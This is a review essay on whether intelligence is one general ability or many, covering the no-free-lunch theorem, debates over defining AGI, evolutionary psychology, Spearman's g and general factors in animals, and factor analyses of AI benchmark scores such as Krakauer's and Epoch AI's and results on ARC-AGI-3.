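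Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert points out that, without some assumption about the world, they have no proof that this works better than keeping the one that does worst. Hardly anybody doubts that it works better, but nobody has managed to write down the assumption that justifies it.

An appeal to simplicity itself needs justification, because how simple a pattern is depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with a short word for "alternate" and no word for "repeat", 0, 1, 0 would be a simpler pattern than 0, 0, 0. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes this point about neural networks and treats the choice of language as part of the assumption that needs defending.

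Past success can't justify an assumption either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the theorem also applies to learning which assumptions work. They imagine a huge population of creatures, each born with one of the possible functions on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are given one number, and any that give the wrong output die. After three days all the survivors have perfect records. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in nineteen of these survivors will live through the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. Natural selection can build on a preference for real patterns, but it can't create one from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry provided the first preference, because randomly jostling molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

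Their own answer is to compare a learner only with rivals that somebody could use, rather than with every conceivable rival. They prove that when the ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, has access to everything its user knows, a rival can do substantially better only if it already contains extra information about the answers. This guarantees that no realistic alternative will be much more accurate than the ideal predictor, but nobody can guarantee that the ideal predictor itself will be accurate.

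This result weakens LeCun's use of the theorem, because a general learner with unlimited computing power and the same information would perform almost as well as a specialist. Real general learners can perform much worse than specialists, because they have too little computing power or lack information the specialist's designers had.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, offer a more practical answer. They argue that many standard learning methods need both data and a model, meaning a set of assumptions about the problem. A statistician can use the same general method on proteins and elections, with a specialised model for each, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the method must change too.

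### What breadth costs

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. They present this as another way of framing the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument. The theorem holds even for learners with unlimited energy, and energy would still be scarce if the theorem were false.

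It is also the better argument, although nobody needs a machine that does infinitely many things. With a finite number of tasks, the energy needed to learn them all depends on how much they have in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten tasks takes 10 units of energy to learn, and that 6 of those units go on material common to all ten. Ten separate specialists would need 100 units. One system that learned the common material once would need 6 + 10 × 4, or 46. But if a protein specialist could use all 46 units to learn about proteins, it would probably predict their shapes better than the general system. A general system can therefore need much less energy than a set of specialists, even when a specialist would still perform best on any one task.

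There is some evidence that tasks compete. Engineers who train one network on several tasks sometimes find that it gets worse at some of them, a problem called negative transfer. Some large models send each query to a few specialised parts of the network, and Goldfeder and colleagues take this as evidence that specialisation works better. They expect a machine that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at the protein task than a specialist, unless it contains something like that specialist.

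That exception matters because a model with specialised parts still gives its users a single system that does many things, even though its structure counts against the claim that intelligence is one capacity. Specialised models can also run short of data, and broader training could then improve them. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", but he hopes that scientists will train a generic model on data from many sources and then adjust it for experiments that produce little data of their own.

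### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They sort the existing definitions by whether a machine must do tasks or learn them, and by which tasks count. They then ask whether each definition is feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They argue that Legg and Hutter's definition fails because no finite system could do well in so many environments, and that Hassabis's, which covers nearly every cognitive task humans can do, fails because it takes humans as the standard and leaves out physical skills. They judge OpenAI's definition both inconsistent and impossible to assess.

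Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. To build it, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and world models, which predict the results of actions. LeCun has a commercial interest in this approach, as Hassabis does in AGI. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

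Learning speed is sensible to measure, but it has problems that the paper finds in other definitions. Testers still have to choose which tasks to time, and they can't include only the useful ones without a definition of usefulness, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave to others. Speed also depends on prior knowledge, so a system trained on every chemistry textbook will learn a new chemistry task quickly without necessarily being more adaptable. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose definition Goldfeder and colleagues call the closest to their own, allows for this by measuring how efficiently a system learns relative to its prior knowledge and experience.

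Their case against today's language models is now less convincing. They argue that small errors accumulate as a model's answer gets longer, making the model unreliable on long tasks. If each step had a 1% chance of a fatal error, a model would complete a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. But this assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, and today's agents often complete day-long programming jobs.

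SAI is also broader than many definitions of AGI, since it includes everything people can do and more. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that "it's the word general" he disagrees with. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* describes a post in which LeCun said real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulating knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point when they prefer Beth's map to Alice's memorised routes. Kahn reported that Hassabis, speaking at Davos, listed learning from a few examples and learning continuously among the abilities that AI still lacked. All of them want a machine that can quickly learn a wide range of new things, and they disagree partly about whether to call it general.

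They still disagree about how such a machine would work. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as a system of systems and expect fast learning to need a variety of models, while Hassabis thinks one general architecture could be enough. But any system that learns a new task quickly must carry over something useful from earlier tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves rely on self-supervised learning to provide "generic knowledge". The more LeCun's adaptable machine relies on this shared knowledge, the closer it comes to the general intelligence he rejects.

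## One ability or many in human and animal minds

Psychologists and biologists have argued for more than a century about whether a mind is one system or many, mostly from two kinds of evidence. Evolutionary psychologists start from the problems our ancestors had to solve, and usually conclude that people have many separate mental mechanisms. Researchers who give people a range of tests find that those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and many conclude that a single general ability contributes to all the scores.

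### Why evolution might favour many mechanisms

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that when two problems need different solutions, a single mechanism for both has to be a compromise, so two separate mechanisms will do better. Vervet monkeys, for example, have a different alarm call for each of their three main predators. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand on its hind legs and search the grass if there is a snake. If vervets used one call for all three, listeners wouldn't know which of these to do.

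Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. To learn by trial and error, a creature has to know what counts as an error, and this differs between domains. Having sex with a brother is an error, but refusing to help him is also an error in many circumstances. Someone who learned to avoid relatives as sexual partners and then avoided them in every other way would do badly.

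People can't discover some of their errors within a lifetime. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964, natural selection favours helping a relative only if the helper's loss in reproductive success is less than the relative's gain multiplied by their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. Suppose a woman would lose 3 units of reproductive success by helping her brother, and he would gain 4. Selection favours refusing, because 3 is more than half of 4. She can't learn this by looking at her brother, and her family will give her bad advice. Her mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours mothers who press for help whenever the gain exceeds the loss. It favours brothers who press for help even when their sister's loss is nearly twice their own gain. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that only natural selection, acting over thousands of generations,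 could have built the right tendency into her.

Their remaining argument is that a mind with no built-in sense of what is relevant would have too many possible actions to consider. A creature that can do ten things at each of ten steps has ten billion plans to choose from, and it could not consider them all in time to escape a lion.

Cosmides and Tooby allow that some mental mechanisms may be general, but they think these could only have been useful when embedded among specialised ones. They answer the evidence from moon rockets and the Boeing 747 by arguing that natural selection can't adapt a species to future problems, so the ability to solve modern problems must be a side effect of mechanisms that evolved for old ones. They add that people are generally rather poor at things like chess and college statistics. This is a reasonable account of where the ability came from, but it doesn't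 make the ability any narrower, because a side effect can be as general as anything that evolution selected for directly.

These arguments, like the no-free-lunch theorem, work well against a mind that starts without assumptions. But evolution can supply assumptions without building a separate mechanism for each problem. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review published with more than twenty replies from other researchers, describes several ways evolution can steer a general learner. Human babies prefer to look at faces. Animals learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers, and they connect nausea with something they tasted rather than something they heard. Young orangutans are wary of things they haven't seen their mother or another familiar orangutan handle. A young animal that copies adults is copying individuals that have managed to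 survive.

Having many goals doesn't require many ways of reasoning either. A person can use the same ability to plan ahead when hungry, cold or in love. Cosmides and Tooby compare mental mechanisms to organs such as the heart and the liver, but an organ specialises in a job rather than a situation. The heart pumps blood whether an animal is hunting, sleeping or running away. Memory and attention could likewise each specialise in one job and still serve every domain.

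Part of the dispute is about the word "module". The philosopher Jerry Fodor used it in 1983 for a mechanism that works quickly, automatically and without access to what the rest of the mind knows. Optical illusions are the standard example, since one line still looks longer than another even after you have measured both and found them equal. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, complain that critics overlook functional specialisation, the main reason evolutionary psychologists talk about modules. A mechanism can specialise in a particular function and still learn from experience. Burkart and colleagues point out that a mind made of modules in this looser sense can easily have general intelligence as well.

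Speed and ease are also poor evidence that a skill evolved. Someone who has solved equations for years does much of the work automatically. Chimpanzees from tool-using groups automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other groups do not.

### The selection task

The best-known experiments on specialised reasoning use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The player is given the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other, and has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

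The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 4, and only a small minority get it right. Turning over the 4 can't expose a violation, since the rule doesn't require consonants to have odd numbers.

People do far better when the rule is about cheating. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 18, and the four cards represent customers in a bar: one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 25 and one aged 16. A clear majority correctly check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, although the puzzle has the same logical form as the one with letters and numbers.

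Cosmides proposed that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement that comes with it. Familiarity with drinking ages could also explain their success, so in experiments published in 1989 she used rules from invented cultures, such as one that allowed only men with a tattoo to eat a certain food. Most people still found the potential cheats, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

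Cosmides and Tooby argue that even different kinds of social reasoning need different rules. From one person's point of view, the only way to cheat in an exchange is to take the benefit without giving what is owed in return. Someone who makes a threat can break it in two ways, by bluffing (not carrying it out when the victim refuses) or by double-crossing (carrying it out even though the victim complied). A mechanism for catching cheats would miss both, so Cosmides and Tooby doubt that social reasoning is a single domain.

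Other psychologists have explained the gap in success without assuming a cheat detector. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued that people learn general rules for reasoning about permission, which cover exchanges and much else. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that choosing A and 4 is a sensible way to gather evidence about whether a rule is true, given how rules usually work outside the laboratory. Dan Sperber and his colleagues showed that people could also do well on rules unrelated to cheating, if the wording brought the relevant cases to mind.

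The two versions also involve different tasks. The player has to find out whether the rule about vowels is true, but only has to find who is breaking the rule about beer, which nobody doubts. This makes it hard to attribute the whole gap in performance to the fact that only the beer version involves cheating.

A further difficulty is that people also do well with safety rules such as "if you clear up spilt blood, you must wear gloves", where nobody is cheating anyone. Evolutionary psychologists can explain this by proposing another mechanism, for avoiding hazards, but Cheng and Holyoak can explain it with the permission rules already in their theory. The experiments are good evidence that people don't simply apply formal logic to every problem, but weaker evidence for a separate mechanism. A general reasoner who used background knowledge and paid attention to the question would also do better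 with the bar problem than with the cards.

### How a general ability could evolve

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that specialised mechanisms exist but think that general ones evolved alongside them. Built-in solutions work for problems that recurred in the past. In uncertain or new surroundings, an animal still has to find food and mates, and general mechanisms give it a fallible but powerful way to do so. On their account, specialised modules supply information, and general mechanisms combine it to solve a new problem. Working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, is especially important to this process. Analogies depend on the same process, because a person has to take an idea out of the setting in which they learned it.

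Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that Chiappe and MacDonald sidestep a paradox, which he credits to Cosmides and Tooby. Natural selection works on conditions that recur over many generations, so it is unclear how it could favour an ability to handle situations that have never occurred before. He suggests that general intelligence is an adaptation to very old abstract relations, such as cause and effect, which still hold in new situations, such as the use of a new tool.

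Nordli and Todd, two of the researchers who replied to Burkart and colleagues, offer another solution to the paradox. The landmarks around an animal's den may stay the same for its whole life but differ from those its parents knew. Natural selection can't build in a map of them, but it can favour the ability to learn them, because every generation faces some surroundings that are stable for only a lifetime. I think describing novelty this way removes the paradox.

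### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results on very different measures, such as school grades and the ability to tell musical pitches apart, and found that children who did well on one tended to do well on the others. Psychologists have since found many times that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern they call the positive manifold. In 1993 John Carroll reviewed more than 460 data sets and found a general factor throughout.

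A general factor is a single number for each person that captures as much as possible of the differences between people's test scores. Spearman called it *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same method to AI benchmarks, reports that *g* usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, the standard measure of how much scores differ between people. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as spatial or verbal skill, and from factors specific to each test. *g* also predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than the narrower abilities do on their own.

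The percentage describes differences between people, so it doesn't mean that half of the mind is general. If everyone had an equally good mechanism for recognising faces, it would contribute nothing to the variance, however much of the brain it used. The mind could therefore contain many of the specialised mechanisms that Cosmides and Tooby propose, which nearly everyone shares, without their showing up in the test results.

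The choice of tests also matters. Howard Gardner, who proposed that people have several relatively independent intelligences, argues in his reply to Burkart and colleagues that IQ tests mostly measure the skills that schools reward. Social tests correlate with general intelligence, but less strongly. Another reply cites an analysis of 3,583 people in which general intelligence had a correlation of only 0.24 with scores on a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes. Two measures with that correlation share about 6% of their variance.

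Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistic from *g* as a cause. The statistic summarises a pattern in test scores that certainly exists. A cause would be something in the head that makes people good at all the tests, and researchers have suggested mental energy, processing speed and a particular brain network. Kovacs and Conway, who also replied to Burkart and colleagues, compare *g* to socioeconomic status. Income and education determine a person's status, and nobody thinks status is a hidden cause of both.

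### Correlations without a general ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate even if no ability is common to them all. Suppose a mind has 100 small elements, which could be pieces of knowledge, habits or connections in the brain, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in another. Each test draws on 50 elements picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50.

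Any element in one test has an even chance of also being in another, so two tests share about 25. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 50, and the part that two tests have in common is 25. The correlation between them is therefore

$$r = \frac{25}{\sqrt{50 \times 50}} = 0.5$$

The overlap varies by chance, but nearly all pairs of tests share between 20 and 30 elements, which gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.6.

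Now take ten such tests and put the scores on a common scale, so that each test has a variance of 1 and the total is 10. When every pair correlates at 0.5, the share of that total that goes to the first component, the single number that captures the most variance, is

$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.55$$

The first component therefore accounts for 55% of the variance, well within the range that psychologists find for *g*, and each of the other nine accounts for only 5%. A researcher who saw these results might well conclude that they had found general intelligence, although the model contains only 100 unrelated elements.

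A single real ability could produce the same table of correlations if it accounted for half the variance in every test and the other half was specific to each test. So we can't tell from the correlations which of the two explanations is right.

Defenders of *g* often point out that test batteries built by different people give nearly the same general factor, with correlations above 0.95. Thomson's model predicts this too. If two researchers each built twenty tests from the 100 elements, their total scores would correlate at about 0.95, because both totals would approximate a person's average strength across all the elements.

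Two more recent theories also explain the correlation between test scores without a single cause. In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and his colleagues published in 2006, abilities start out independent and help one another grow. For instance, a child with a larger vocabulary can learn more from books, and what she reads gives her more to reason about. In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, each test uses some specialised processes and some that control attention and working memory. Scores correlate because many tests use the same control processes.

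| Explanation | Why the tests correlate | What training should do |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Every test uses it | Training it should improve every test |
| Thomson's model | Tests happen to share elements | Gains should spread only as far as the trained elements do |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another to grow | Gains should spread gradually as a person develops |
| Process overlap | Many tests use the same control processes | Training those processes should help on many tests, and training specialised ones on few |

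Someone can reject *g* as a cause and still believe the mind has general abilities. Kovacs and Conway, for example, think fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge, is real and works across domains. They deny only that it is the same as *g*, which also reflects vocabulary and other acquired knowledge.

### General factors in animals

Burkart and colleagues reviewed attempts to find a general factor in other species. Mice provide the most consistent evidence. In a typical experiment, researchers test several dozen mice on five tasks, which include finding a way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to avoid a shock. A general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance. In one study of 43 mice, differences in running speed, balance, strength and fear did not explain this factor. In another, mice with higher scores were also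 better at working out an efficient way to search a complicated maze. There are exceptions, including a study of 60 mice in which the largest factor accounted for only 19% of the variance.

Studies conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. One study tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks, found a general factor, and estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it. An earlier study used a similar battery on 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no single factor in either group. Since most psychologists accept that people have a general factor, the result for the children suggests that the battery may have been poorly suited to detecting one, or that the factor is harder to detect at that age.

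Researchers can also compare whole species. Among 62 species of primate, one factor accounted for 65% of the variance in how often scientists had reported innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food. Species with larger brains scored higher. But researchers who gave the same tests to individuals from several species have mostly failed to find a general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that these studies involved too few animals, or species too similar in ability.

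Several replies question whether any of this amounts to general intelligence. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch expect a general factor in most animal species, however their minds are organised, because a harmful mutation that affects several abilities will usually make all of them worse. Franck Ramus extends the argument to any gene that affects several brain functions, and to nutrition and disease. A species whose minds consisted entirely of specialised modules could therefore still show a general factor, because each animal's modules would all have developed from the same genes and food.

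Comparisons between species also have problems. David Shuker and his colleagues point out that scientists see more of every kind of behaviour when they watch a large group, which makes species that live in such groups look more inventive, more sociable and more deceitful all at once. Ludwig Huber adds that published reports can be a poor guide to ability. For example, observers have rarely reported true imitation in marmosets and their close relatives, but careful laboratory tests have demonstrated it. New Caledonian crows are famous for using tools, yet experiments have not shown that they are clearly cleverer than carrion crows, which don't use tools.

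Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suspect that many of the tests measure only how fast an animal learns to associate a cue with a reward. That ability would be much simpler than reasoning, but it would still be general if the same animals learned quickly about colours, places and smells.

Charles Locurto objects that nobody has shown that an animal's general factor predicts success in life, as *g* does in people. The little evidence on this comes from bowerbirds, whose males build structures of sticks to attract females. Males with higher general scores mated more often in a study of 21 birds, but not in a study of 11.

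### What could decide the question

Correlations can't show how many mechanisms a mind has, because one ability, 100 unrelated elements or a shared set of harmful mutations can each produce correlations. Genetic studies have the same problem. One study estimated a correlation of 0.74 between the genetic influences on *g* and those on mathematics, but those genes could act through one ability or affect many separate ones.

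Experiments that change one ability and measure the others are more informative. In a study of 29 mice, long training in working memory raised the animals' general scores, but the effect was smaller when the training demanded less attention. This result is hard to explain if the tests share only a history of mutations, but it fits process overlap theory and a single general ability equally well. Researchers still dispute whether such training in people improves anything beyond the practised tasks and very similar ones.

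Some disorders damage certain abilities and spare others, which is evidence against a single ability behind all thinking. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, typically remember words much better than locations. Animals also have specialised abilities. Birds that hide food, for example, evolved excellent memories for their hiding places. According to Burkart and colleagues, such abilities sometimes carry over fully to other tasks, sometimes partly and sometimes not at all. A mind can therefore contain mechanisms that evolved for one purpose and now serve several, which is surprising if minds are either strictly divided into modules or rely on a single all-purpose ability.

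Even a strong general factor would not settle how much learning in one domain helps in another. Someone with a high *g* will probably learn both tax law and oncology faster than most people, but after mastering tax law she will still have nearly all of oncology to learn.

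## One ability or many in AI systems

AI researchers can look for a general factor as Spearman did, by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks for AI systems) as a test. They then calculate how strongly the models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. If models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at history and programming, the scores form a positive manifold and yield a general factor, written *G* for AI models.

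In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, which ranged from school arithmetic to medical genetics and reading passages on European history. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

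*G* probably came out stronger than *g* partly because of the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so chance affects its scores less than a person's. The tests were also all text-based, and none measured spatial ability. Three tests of knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test counted three times. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than for people.

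The models were also less independent of one another than human test-takers are. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models, many of them slight variants of others, and finished by dropping any whose name closely resembled that of another model of the same size. But two developers can adapt the same base model and give the results different names. The 591 models therefore probably include many that are closely related, as if a psychologist had tested several hundred people from a few dozen families.

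The two researchers wrote that it was "unclear" whether the *G* they had found measures achievement, meaning what a model has already learned, or intelligence, which would let the model handle something new. Krakauer overstates their finding when he describes them as concluding that it measures achievement.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 major models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Well over half the possible scores are missing, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and nobody goes back to run early models on new ones. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. Nineteen of the models had scores on all of five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems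 and PhD-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those scores.

Some of this reflects progress over time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate if the table mixes models from 2023 and 2025. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so release date can't be the whole explanation. But models released in the same month can also differ enormously in size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between *G* and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, so *G* may partly reflect how much a developer spent.

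Krakauer's most striking result comes from dividing the models into four periods and repeating the calculation on four benchmarks, leaving out PhD-level science.

| Period | Number of models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

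He thinks *G* peaked while every company was taking the same approach, training larger networks on more text. It then declined as companies specialised and introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The last figure is weak evidence for this. If four models had completely unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still capture roughly 60% of the variance on average, because so few points always lie more or less along some line. Krakauer says that his significance test doesn't work on a group this small. His comparison on all five benchmarks is stronger evidence. With seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Both shares are well above chance, since in random shufflings of the same scores the first component passed 58% only about one time in twenty. But he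 didn't test whether the drop from 92% to 77% could be due to chance.

Even a real fall needn't mean that abilities have come apart. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a part specific to that benchmark, and the specific part always has a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9 among the models, any two benchmarks correlate at 9/10, and the first component of four benchmarks captures

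$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.9}{4} = 92.5\%$$

Now suppose the models become more alike, and the variance of general ability drops to 1. The correlation falls to 1/2 and the share to

$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.5}{4} = 62.5\%$$

These invented numbers reproduce nearly all of Krakauer's decline, although the models in the example depend on general ability in exactly the same way before and after. Old benchmarks have this effect as scores approach the maximum. Once all the good models score above 90% on a test, their scores barely reflect differences in general ability, and quirks of the test account for more of the remaining variation.

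Krakauer also argues that models now gain some abilities at the expense of others. He subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks count about equally towards the first component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above average on one benchmark must be below average on others. This forces the average correlation to about −1/4, whatever the models' abilities. The correlations that stayed positive are more interesting, such as those between competition mathematics and PhD-level science, and between school arithmetic and programming. The first of these fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, which may reflect specialisation or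 may just be chance, with only seven models.

Krakauer emphasizes the programming test, whose loading (its weight in the general factor) is 0.45 among five benchmarks but only 0.20 among six. He suggests that tools such as code interpreters have taken over procedural work. But the two figures come from different samples, with 19 models for the five benchmarks and only nine for all six, so nobody can tell whether the change came from the tools, the extra benchmark or the missing models. *G* rotated by 6.4 degrees after the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 entered the data. Krakauer calls this "the great rotation", but the weights before and after are almost identical.

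### A single score for every model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has gone further and put nearly all models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model one number for capability, *C*, and each benchmark one number for difficulty, *D*. They then assume that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. By their estimate the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, so on a benchmark with an α of 2, a year's progress would take the leading score from 50% to 75%.

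They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. A model's capability also predicted how long a task it could complete, measured by the time a human would take, which is a more practical measure than an exam mark. Epoch AI now updates the scale regularly as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

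Ho and colleagues don't believe that a single number captures everything a model can do, and say they assumed it for simplicity. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the single number predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in such misses. On its larger and more varied set of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, the first component captured only about half the variance, much less than Krakauer's 90%. A second component, which was borderline statistically significant, separated agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, from vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague who saw the list of benchmarks said "it's Claude", and the five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models.

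Yet model rankings correlate almost as strongly between benchmarks on different subjects as between benchmarks on the same subject. Epoch AI sorted about 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories (its methods notes swap the two figures). It warns that such correlations run high when a benchmark covers many years of models. As in Krakauer's table, the reason is that a much older model, such as GPT-2 from 2019, will rank below a recent one, such as Claude Opus 4.5, on any subject.

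### Skill and learning

All these studies measure what models can already do. Chollet argued in 2019 that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, given its prior knowledge and practice. By this definition, a test should measure the learning speed that Chen and his colleagues set aside.

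ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Chollet began, is an attempt to do so. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games, and every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder.

That gap closed within the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 81.2% in the results the foundation released on December 4, which Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

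These scores come from the foundation's standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Developers also have software that preserves a model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of turning these features on for GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3% to 100%, and the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%.

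ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the effects of memory from those of reasoning. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed. With the developer's software, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one for no extended reasoning. Its apparent inability to learn new games was therefore mostly a failure to retain what it had learned.

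GPT-6 Astra also learned from less practice than people did. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions they needed to finish each level. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

By Chollet's definition, though, the number of actions is only part of the measure, because it counts practice within the game but not what the player knew beforehand. People also start with a good deal of knowledge, but a language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read, probably including descriptions of thousands of other games. The model also uses more energy. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of roughly nine games, while GPT-6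 Astra's best run over the whole test cost nearly $19,000. The foundation doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games are small and closed and their rules never change.

A high score on such a test doesn't require a general system either. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles. The winner of the previous year's competition scored 24.03% on the private leaderboard. A model that small almost certainly couldn't draft a contract or find a bug in a large program.

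Larger systems can reach high scores by combining many parts. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22 on the puzzles and 75.56 on the games. For the games, each agent tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saved the confirmed and rejected guesses in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. This is at least as consistent with a package of mechanisms as with a single one, though it describes how engineers build a good player rather than how many abilities a language model has.

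### The uneven profile

Despite the general factor, a model near the top of one test may not be near human level on another. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic disciplines. The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's.

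Comparing Fable 5.2 with people shows its unevenness better than comparing the two percentages, since any test can be made harder. Hardly anyone could answer three quarters of the questions on such a wide-ranging exam, whereas professionals had already completed all of the freelance projects for pay, and Fable 5.2 failed to match their work on most of them. But the low scores are rising quickly. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

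AI models can have uneven abilities even when their test scores reveal a general factor. The factor is based on correlations, which show whether models that do better on one test also do better on others. If every model is superb at exams and mediocre at freelance work, and the better models are a little better at both, scores on the two will be strongly correlated. A single score such as Epoch AI's can therefore rank models well and still be a poor guide to which jobs any of them could take over.

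In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a definition of AGI with ten parts, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used catalogue of human mental abilities that Ilić and Gignac also used to choose their tests. In Krakauer's summary, a machine counts as AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Separate scores for the ten abilities reveal gaps that a total would hide. A machine with full marks on nine and none on the tenth would average 90%, but if the tenth were long-term memory, it would have to relearn its job every day. Memory could then limit its performance on most of what an employer wanted, as it limited GPT-6 Astra's performance in the games.

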